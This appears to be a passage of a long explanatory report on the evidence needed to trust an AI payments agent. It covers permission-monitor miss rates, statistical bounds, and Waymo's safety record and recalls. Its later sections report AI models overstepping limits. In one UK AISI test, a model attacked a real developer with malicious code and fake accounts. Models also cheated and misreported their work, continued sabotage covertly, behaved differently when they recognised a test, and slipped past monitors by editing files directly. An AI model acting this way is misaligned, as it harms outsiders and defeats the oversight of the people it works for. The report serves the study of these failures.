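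Even 800 alarms a day is a lot if fraud is rare. If one payment in a million is harmful and the monitor catches 89 per cent of these, it would raise about 4,500 false alarms for every true one. Clerks who handled the alarms would soon learn that nearly all of them are false, and approval fatigue would return in another form.

The 17 per cent figure comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The monitor missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a person who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to some code) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. Anthropic said that the monitor might be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action,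 and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Why the same monitor missed 17 per cent and 81 per cent

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran the first independent test of this monitor and found that it missed 81.0 per cent of unsafe actions. They wrote 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were not. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computer cluster where other people's jobs have very similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected things the user had not authorised, and 115 of those went ahead.

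The monitor does not check edits inside a project. When the usual command for deleting stored files was missing, the agent often edited the list of files directly, and such edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Among the actions that the monitor did check, it missed 70.3 per cent of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the safe ones. The agent completed 32.8 per cent of the tasks safely with the monitor and 29.7 per cent without it.

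Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict the 17 per cent. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work in which somebody had noticed an agent going too far. The independent test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and its main figure includes actions that bypassed the monitor. The August experiment, which found an 11 per cent miss rate, used commands that were clearly dangerous whatever the user had asked for. These figures can all be right, but a bank that wants to know its own miss rate has to test the monitor on its own invoices.

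A November retest, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found a further reason for the high miss rates. It ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and on two competitors, Codex and Qwen Code. The monitors missed 54 per cent of the out-of-bounds actions in Claude Code, 93 per cent in Codex and 80 per cent in Qwen Code. But 132 of the 143 such actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The monitor had no information showing, for example, that the user meant only Alex's files.

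When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the monitors' miss rates on the same actions fell to between 8 and 26 per cent, and the monitors blocked fewer legitimate actions. The agents also improved, proposing no out-of-bounds actions in 384 new attempts with the limits stated. Using a stronger monitor model did not have this effect. It missed slightly more actions for two of the products, and for the third it missed fewer only because it refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block.

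These results favour written operating limits over more capable monitors, but the test was generous because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key. That made the limits complete and correct, whereas a bank writing its own will leave something out. Even with complete limits, Codex's monitor approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it rated the likely damage as small or reversible.

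Restricting what a monitor reads can protect it from manipulation, but can also hide information it needs to judge an action. Anthropic withholds the results of the agent's tool calls from its monitor because an attacker could hide instructions in them. It also removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to allow an action. But a command to cancel job 4819 doesn't show whose job it is. When Yang and colleagues tested monitors under a common procedure, with the limits stated, the monitors missed 60 per cent of the wrongful cancellations without access to earlier results and 4 per cent with access. The payments bank could avoid much of this conflict by giving its monitor the supplier's record straight from the database, without the text of the invoice.

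It is harder to assess how well monitors catch deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions for Anthropic. The monitor missed 12 per cent of them, then 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. In another commissioned test, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through hidden instructions succeeded while the monitor was on. But without the monitor, such attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so the monitor had very little to stop. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Other companies' monitoring also needs outside testing. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in another company's monitoring of its own internal agents.

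### A person and a monitor together

In Anthropic's experiment, people missed 86.4 per cent of the dangerous commands and the monitor missed 11 per cent. If a person and a monitor both checked every action, and either could block it, they would together miss 0.864 × 0.11, or about 9.5 per cent, assuming their misses were independent, which is only slightly better than the monitor alone.

Testers were more likely to miss a command if the monitor had missed it too. Anthropic reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the monitor allowed. That left 110 of the 1,053 commands, or 10.4 per cent, that got past both. The testers had refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the monitor blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. If the misses had been independent, adding a person would have cut the monitor's miss rate by 1.5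 percentage points, but it cut the rate by only about 0.6.

If these rates held for payments and 20 payments a day were fraudulent, the monitor alone would miss about 2.2 of them. Adding 208 clerks to check every payment would stop one more fraud roughly every nine days.

The result also depends on who makes the final decision. In a third group in Yan's experiment, an AI model reviewed the assistant's actions first and referred doubtful ones to the user. It referred all seven cases of overreach, and people then approved 46 per cent of them. Suppose a monitor flags 89 of every 100 harmful payments and clerks release 46 per cent of those. They would release 41, so the system would stop only 48, compared with 89 if the monitor blocked every payment it flagged. Clerks might be stricter with a suspected fraud than Yan's participants were with a lounge pass, but a bank that lets people release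 blocked payments should still count how many they release wrongly.

Defenders of individual approval can reply that these reviewers were unusually weak. If trained clerks caught 60 per cent of the forgeries the monitor missed, the combined miss rate would be 0.4 × 0.11, or 4.4 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the monitor alone. But the bank cannot assume this from a clerk's overall catch rate, because a clerk who catches 60 per cent of all forgeries might catch very few of those the monitor misses. To find out, the bank can plant forged invoices that the monitor missed in tests among the clerks' work.

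A person adds most when they have information that the monitor lacks. If a phone call to the supplier catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent account changes that the monitor passes (the invented figure from the bank's assurance case), the two together miss 0.1 × 0.11, or 1.1 per cent. Hossain and colleagues' own monitor recorded where each file came from and could report that it lacked the evidence to decide. It detected 89 per cent of 120 violations. They propose a similar division of work, in which the undecided cases go to a person with a note of what is missing. The clerk could then phone the supplier with a specific question, such as whether it really has changed banks.

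## How much evidence shows that harmful decisions are rare

The number of harmful payments that get through depends on how many the agent attempts and how well people and monitors catch them. A bank that wants to stop reviewing each payment has to show that the agent attempts very few harmful ones. The rarer harmful payments are, the more payments someone has to check before a record with no failures is useful evidence.

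### The rule of three

Suppose clerks check 400 of the agent's payments and find no errors. The failure rate could be zero, but it could also be one in 1,000, since an agent with that rate would make 400 payments without an error about two times in three. The rate is almost certainly not one in 20, because the chance of 400 payments without an error would then be about one in 800 million.

Statisticians usually draw the line at the failure rate that would give a clean run a 5 per cent chance. If *p* is the failure rate and failures are independent, each payment is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* payments are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore the value of *p* that solves

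(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 400 payments with no errors, the bound is 0.75 per cent, which would still allow 1,500 wrong payments a day. If the first 250 patients in Utah's prescription trial produced no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent.

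The bound means that an agent with a true rate above 3/*n* would have produced such a clean run less than one time in 20, which is not the same as a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Calculating the probability that the agent is safe also requires a judgement about how safe it was likely to be before the checks began.

For a serious failure, such as paying a large sum to a fraudster, the bank might want a rate below one in 10 million. At 73 million payments a year, that allows about seven such failures annually. To show that the rate is this low, clerks need to check 30 million payments and find no such failure. This takes 150 days if they check every payment, but about 41 years if they check 1 per cent.

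Sampling spreads the checks out but doesn't reduce their number. At €2.50 per five-minute check, 30 million checks cost €75 million with or without sampling, and finishing them in 150 days would take more than 2,000 clerks.

A good agent can also fail this test. An agent that causes an average of one serious failure in 10 million payments will average three in 30 million, and has only a 5 per cent chance of causing none. An agent with half that failure rate has a 22 per cent chance of causing none, and one with a tenth of it has a 74 per cent chance. The claim can still be supported after a single failure, but the requirement rises from 30 million payments to about 47 million.

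The bank needs much less evidence if it only wants to show that the agent is no worse than the clerks it replaces. If clerks send one payment in 100,000 to a fraudster, 300,000 checked payments with no such error are enough, and the bank can collect these in 150 days by checking 1 per cent of payments. But someone first has to measure the clerks' failure rate just as carefully.

### What the auditors miss

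If auditors notice only a fraction *d* of failures, the chance that a payment fails and an auditor notices is *p* × *d*, so the number of payments needed rises to 3/(*pd*). The table shows how long the bank would need to support a claim of fewer than one serious failure in 10 million. The lowest value of *d* is the 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. Auditors who work out each payment for themselves should notice a larger share of failures.

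| Share of failures noticed | All payments checked | 1% of payments checked |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 days | 41 years |
| 60% | 250 days | 68 years |
| 13.6% | 3 years | 302 years |

A single value of *d* can also hide a type of failure that auditors never notice. For example, a clerk who checks payments only against the bank's own records will pass every fraud in which a criminal has altered those records. For such frauds *d* is zero, so no number of clean audits can show that they are rare.

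A bank learns of some failures without an audit, because suppliers complain when their money does not arrive. If it waits 60 days for complaints, it is in effect checking every payment for this error. If suppliers report 90 per cent of misdirected payments, the bank needs about 33 million payments, or 167 days' worth, plus the 60-day wait. Relying on complaints works much less well for overpayments, which recipients have less reason to report.

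The rule of three also assumes that each payment is a separate test. Suppose the agent handles invoices in batches of 100 that share a template, and gets each batch either entirely right or entirely wrong. Thirty million payments are then only 300,000 separate tests, and a run without failures supports a claim of at most one failure in 100,000 payments, not one in 10 million. The rule also assumes that the agent stays the same throughout, so a model update in the fourth month could leave the bank with much less evidence than it thought.

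### Checking where the money is

So far every payment has counted equally, but a bank cares more about losing €50,000 than €200. Suppose the bank loses €50,000 for each wrong payment among the agent's 2,000 large daily payments, and €200 for each wrong one among the other 198,000. The bank's 25 clerks can check 2,400 payments a day.

The bank could choose the 2,400 payments its clerks check each day at random from all payments. In a year they would check 876,000, and if they found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 292,000, or 250 failures a year. But only about 24 of the payments checked each day would be large, so the bank could not rule out that all 250 failures were large ones, which would cost €12.5 million.

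Alternatively, the clerks could check all 2,000 large payments and a random 400 of the small ones. After a clean year, the bound for large payments would be three failures a year, costing €150,000. For small payments it would be about 1,485 failures, costing €297,000. The bound on total failures rises from 250 to 1,488, but the possible loss falls from €12.5 million to under €450,000. Using two bounds at once lowers the overall confidence to about 90 per cent. Clerks can also check the large payments before the bank sends them, which prevents losses while building up the record.

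This design works because the bank knows in advance which payments are large. It helps less with a loss that has never happened. Suppose there is one chance in ten each year that the agent sends a whole month-end payment run, worth €50 million, to the wrong accounts. The average loss is €5 million a year, more than from all the other failures together, but after one year an agent with this flaw would usually have the same record as an agent without it.

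By the rule of three, showing that such an event happens less than once in ten years takes 30 years without one. No bank will wait that long, and the agent will change before then. A cap on how much the agent can pay out in an hour is better protection, because engineers can test it in an afternoon.

### The limits engineers reached in 1993

Engineers did this calculation for aircraft long before anyone applied it to AI agents. Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340 years on a thousand computers running day and night.

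NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods could not establish reliability at this level. They also rejected two possible solutions. One was to extrapolate from the rate at which engineers find and fix faults, but this also required too much testing. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that a fault in one would not matter if the others were correct.

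If each of two versions of a program fails in one hour out of 100,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can confirm this independence by experiment, since joint failures that rare would take as long to observe as the failures of a single ultra-reliable program. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, later a critic of safety cases, had already reported evidence against independence. They tested 27 separately written versions of one program, which failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

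A bank that multiplies its agent's failure rate by its monitor's miss rate makes the same assumption, although the two may share weaknesses.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) thought that demonstrating that a system is very dependable was more often beyond the state of the art than building one. By their rule of thumb, someone who starts with no view about a system and sees it run for a certain time without failure should give only about even odds that it will run for as long again without failure. So after 150 days without a serious failure, the bank should not be surprised by one in the next 150. In a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify "relatively modest".

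Measurement is still useful despite these results. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He worried that people who only follow a standard would miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, while acknowledging that it is hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

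The payments agent is easier to assess than a flight computer because it makes many decisions and the bank can tolerate a few failures. The bank could demonstrate a failure rate of one in 10 million if it can find a cheap way to check every payment. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion would take 41 years, even with every payment checked.

Driverless cars present a similar problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they were at least as safe, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death (three divided by the average rate). A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require observing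 about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, and that developers would need other kinds of evidence.

### Starting from what the bank already knows

A bank already has some evidence about its agent, including test results and the code that enforces the limits. It may also know how a similar agent has performed elsewhere. Bayesian inference can combine this prior evidence with a new record. Its usual form requires someone to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before seeing the record, and few experts could do this honestly.

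Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. An expert states a single belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 100 million. The method then uses the worst case for everything the expert has not specified.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out how little such a claim supports on its own. In the worst case, the failure rate is exactly the claimed rate, *y*, if the expert is right, and the system fails every time if the expert is wrong. If the expert's doubt is *x*, the chance that the next decision fails is then about *x* + *y*. For the payments agent this is 10 per cent, almost all of it from the expert's doubt.

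A clean record soon rules out very high failure rates, since an agent that always fails would fail on its first payment. If the bank's target is one failure in 10 million payments, the hardest possibility to rule out is an agent only slightly worse than that. The bank starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the agent is as good as the expert thinks. If the agent then makes 8.3 million payments without a serious failure, the bank can update those odds. An agent with the failure rate the expert expects, one in 100 million, would do this 92 per cent of the time, while an agent with a rate just above one in 10 million would do it 44 per cent of the time. The clean record therefore multiplies the odds by 92/44, or about 2.1, which raises them to 19 to 1, or 95 per cent confidence.

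So the bank needs 8.3 million clean payments instead of 30 million. Clerks would reach that number in 42 days if they checked every payment, or in about 11 years if they checked 1 per cent. But the number needed rises quickly as the expert becomes less sure. With 75 per cent confidence at the start, the bank needs 20.5 million clean payments. With 50 per cent, it needs almost 33 million, slightly more than under the rule of three.

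The method makes conservative assumptions about anything the expert leaves out, but it accepts the expert's claim without checking it. If the expert's initial confidence should have been 50 per cent, the bank will report 95 per cent confidence after 8.3 million payments when it should report 68 per cent. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case also started out confident that the aircraft was safe. The expert's confidence has to rest on evidence other than the payment record, or the bank will count the same payments twice. The method also shares the simple calculation's other assumptions, including that failures are independent and that auditors notice them.

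Knowing in advance how a failure happens can reduce the testing needed even further. Suppose one payment in 100,000 rests on a forged invoice. To keep losses from forgeries below one payment in 10 million, the agent may accept no more than one forgery in 100. By the rule of three, 300 forged invoices are enough to test this if the agent rejects them all, and the bank could run that test in a day.

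This is probably the cheapest useful evidence a bank can get, but it covers only failures that begin with a forgery. It also requires knowing how common forgeries are, and that rate may change as criminals adapt. The 300 test invoices would have to be as varied and convincing as real forgeries, and the agent would have to treat them the same way.

### What Waymo's record shows

The fullest public record of this kind comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about 182 crashes in which somebody was injured, 82 per cent fewer than the 1,023 expected for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95 per cent fewer than the roughly 58 expected for human drivers.

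The comparison counts every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police reports, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes because an estimated 32 per cent of them are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

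Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes its data, and outsiders have reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This reduction is smaller than the one Waymo found, which may be because the mix of crashes was different.

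The results behind the average vary a good deal by crash type and city. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The overall reduction was 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles. Waymo also combines data from all its software releases, which gives it enough miles for a statistical test but makes the result less informative about the current version.

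The record also reflects the work of remote staff, who can provide information when a car requests it in an unusual situation. It is therefore evidence about the software and staff together. If Waymo cut its remote staff, its past miles would be weaker evidence about future ones, just as the payments bank could not rely on its old record if it stopped phoning suppliers about changed accounts.

### What it can show about deaths

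Waymo's 271.3 million miles nearly match the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their calculation assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and one person died. Nobody blamed Waymo, but a count of deaths regardless of fault has to include this one.

Even with no deaths, the 95 per cent upper bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is the American average. With one death, it would be about 1.7. The data on deaths alone are therefore consistent with the cars being much safer than human drivers or somewhat more dangerous. The comparison is also rough, because the national figure counts people killed on all kinds of road, while Waymo counts crashed vehicles on city streets. Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to test deaths separately.

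The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. If Waymo had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, the upper bound on its expected number is about 7.8, which is still about 87 per cent fewer, leaving aside uncertainty in the human figure. Deaths probably also fall when serious crashes fall this much, because speeding, drink and distraction contribute to many deaths, and the software is designed to keep to the speed limit and cannot get drunk.

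Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results support the same conclusion, but they cover only crashes that human drivers caused. A car that rarely crashes could still have an unusual fault that kills somebody the first time it causes a crash, and neither the injury figures nor the simulations would reveal it.

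Waymo uses a safety case to argue that its cars are safe enough before it releases each version, and uses crash data afterwards to check whether the process worked. It does not treat the crash record itself as proof that the cars are safe enough. This is sensible, because a company cannot wait for hundreds of millions of miles of driving before every software update.

### Off the freeway

The 82 per cent figure applies only to driving on city streets, because Waymo has driven too little on freeways for a statistical test. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts had also pointed out that the cars were restricted to urban roads Waymo had mapped in advance. In 2026 the cars repeatedly had problems on freeways.

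NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing by Waymo that the US road safety regulator published, describes the first incidents. One car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

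Those 13 incidents happened on three days. All the cars run similar software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next to arrive is likely to mishandle it too. Anyone who treated the incidents as 13 independent failures would misjudge both how often the fault appears and how much harm it could do each time. The payments agent has the same weakness, because if it misreads an invoice format once, it will probably misread that format all day.

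The June update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, then three on 9 November. Shortly afterwards, a car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department noted that workers were in the construction zones and that the incidents had continued despite the measures taken after May. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

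The ban is compatible with the 82 per cent figure. Driving on city streets gave regulators little evidence about freeways, and a count of injury crashes would have excluded all 11 autumn incidents, because nobody reported a collision or injury in any of them. The department acted on near misses, which provide evidence sooner because they are more common than injuries, although nobody knows how many entries into a construction zone correspond to one worker's death. A bank could similarly count wrong payments that were returned only because the recipient's account had closed.

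Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, which according to Rivers appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. A recall of this kind usually means a software update. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final remedy for this by the end of the month and was keeping its cars off freeways instead. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had already updated the software by 6 November.

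Earlier recalls also concerned situations too specific to show up in an average. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus's red lights were flashing.

Waymo had updated the software to fix the school bus problem, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. Waymo's fleet was growing, so more violations do not necessarily mean a higher rate, but an effective fix should have left very few of them.

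## Whether behaviour in tests carries over into use

Waymo's record on city streets was a poor guide to how its cars would handle a closed freeway lane. The rule of three would not have helped, because it is valid only if future cases resemble those already checked. For an AI agent, future cases may differ because conditions change, the supplier updates the model, attackers choose what the agent sees, or the model recognises a test and behaves differently.

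### How use differs from tests

Distribution shift occurs when the cases a system handles in use differ from those in its tests. Suppose the payments agent gets one payment in a thousand wrong when the recipient's account has recently changed, and one in a million wrong otherwise. If 1 per cent of payments go to changed accounts, it makes about two wrong payments a day. Then two large banks merge and give their customers new account numbers, and the share rises to 10 per cent. The agent now makes about 20 wrong payments a day, although its error rate for each kind of payment is unchanged. A bank that tracks these error rates separately can predict the increase, but not how the agent will handle a kind of payment that is new to it. When the Bank of England surveyed banks in 2020, about a third of them said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse.

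An update to the model undermines the record more abruptly. Suppose the new version is better overall but sometimes reads "1.250" on a German invoice as one and a quarter instead of one thousand two hundred and fifty. The old version's error-free payments provide no evidence about this fault. If the supplier updates the model every 60 days, the agent makes 12 million payments between updates. Even if the bank checked every payment and found no serious failure, it could claim only that the rate of serious failures was below one in 4 million, and it would have to start again after the next update.

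Criminals choose which forged invoices to send. Suppose one forged layout in 10,000 fools the agent. If the bank tests the agent on 300 random forgeries, the agent has a 97 per cent chance of rejecting them all. But a criminal with access to the same commercial model can try 50,000 layouts in private, find about five that work, and send the bank only those. The agent would then accept nearly every forgery it received.

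Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, which may change how it behaves. Invented invoices tend to have round sums and suppliers with generic names, and a test payment leaves every balance unchanged. An agent that noticed these clues might query every changed account in the bank's tests but pay such accounts without a query in real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution until the test ended. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model could learn such behaviour in training without anybody intending it.

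### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well several models could attack computer networks. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

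In the worst of these runs, Mythos 5 first tried the permitted approaches and failed. It then attacked a real software project whose developer was not involved in the test, submitting malicious code and using fake accounts to press for its approval. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that an outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious, and the project never accepted it. A person reviewing a single decision stopped the attack, which favours per-decision review. AISI found no real-world harm.

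In some of the tests, AISI had also mistakenly forbidden the use of the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to use that network in 7 of 10 runs of these tests. A bank should expect similar contradictions in the instructions given to its agent. A customer might tell the agent to pay every invoice by Friday and also to wait for a manager who is away until Monday.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had given little warning. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, and reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark of resistance to hidden instructions. That benchmark measures whether outsiders can hijack a model, but nobody had hijacked Mythos 5 in AISI's test.

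### What the model said and what it did

AISI then replayed the run in a simulation with no internet connection. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary, and the researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 had submitted the malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that they added up to 16 statements indicating that the developer was a real person unconnected to the test. With all 16 statements added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. Yet when the researchers paused the replay and asked Mythos 5 about the attack, only about four statements were needed for it to usually answer that the attack would be harmful and out of scope.

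Most of the other models in this experiment also showed a gap between answers and actions, though a smaller one, and for some it nearly disappeared when the researchers asked a slightly different question. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the runs in which it attacked contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack with poor arguments that its target was part of the simulation. In 12 per cent of its answers about whether the developer was real, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic had released it in June of that year. All the bad arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion allowed them to finish the task, but had no access to the training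 data that could confirm this.

A direct prohibition worked much better than facts about the target. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. That is still worrying, but the result fits the earlier finding that coding agents overstep less when told their limits.

Timing also mattered. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, but only 13 per cent when researchers first inserted remarks about possible harm into its reasoning. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2 per cent of cases, and in 5 per cent when given more information. AISI's replays started when the attack was already in preparation, which probably explains why facts about the target made no difference. A bank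 would therefore do better to check an agent's plan before it starts than to rely on the agent to reconsider halfway through.

These results make an agent's stated values weaker evidence of how it will behave. Suppose the bank asks its agent whether it would pay into an account that nobody has confirmed, and the agent gives an excellent answer. The bank has learned that the agent can state the rule, but it has learned much less about what the agent will do after 40 tool calls, when the invoice is due in an hour and nobody is answering the supplier's phone.

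A model's account of its own past conduct has similar problems. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated when UK AISI looked for cheating on cyber tasks in July, and most would not admit it when asked. In an earlier set of tests, AISI gave models a history in which they had already begun to sabotage some research. In 65 per cent of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, continued the sabotage, it reasoned about doing so but presented its work as harmless. The figure for two other Claude models was 5 to 8 per cent.

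### Why newer models attacked less

To see whether the July attack was an isolated event, AISI wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack somebody outside its task. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver an attack in 60 per cent of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent, although most of Opus 4.8's runs ended early for lack of space. The rate was 1 per cent or less for three Claude models released after Mythos 5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Updating to a newer version could therefore have made a customer's agent much more or much less likely to attempt an attack.

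Anthropic and AISI differ over what the improvement in the Claude models means. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI observes that the newer models also suspected far more often that they were being tested, which may be why they behaved better. Mythos 5 wrote down this suspicion in only 2 per cent of runs.

Both explanations could be partly right, and a 2025 experiment shows how hard it is to separate them. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model reasoned more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this reasoning reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

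An agent can also pass a test because it lacked the opportunity to misbehave. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack in AISI's scenarios, but in its written reasoning it mainly gave practical obstacles as the reason, rather than the harm or the limits of its task. Its more capable successors found fewer obstacles or got round them. Similarly, a bank could wrongly conclude that its agent was safe if the agent never overpaid anyone in a trial where every account held too little money to overpay.

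### How often models recognise a test

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for human judges and 50 per cent for guessing. The study measured whether models could recognise tests when asked, which is different from noticing them unprompted. When Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, the model remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts.

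Later measurements vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Mythos 5 wrote about a possible test of its conduct in 2 per cent of AISI's runs, but identified such a test 45 per cent of the time when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic researchers found internal signs of suspicion in about 29 per cent of transcripts where Mythos Preview had written nothing about a test, which reading its written reasoning alone would have missed.

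It is difficult to remove the clues that an agent is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI described a closed test environment from which the institute had tried to remove identifying information. The agent placed there still worked out AISI's name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Suspicion can also make behaviour look worse than it would be in use. Thinking that people are judging its conduct gives a model a reason to be careful, but it may see no harm in an attack if it thinks its surroundings are fake. In 89 per cent of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might have attacked less often on a real network. But Mythos 5 also claimed that its target was simulated when the target was a real person. OpenAI has found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of traffic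 from its own staff's real work. If the payments agent reasoned this way about the same share of its payments, it would doubt the reality of about 1,500 genuine payments a day. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation.

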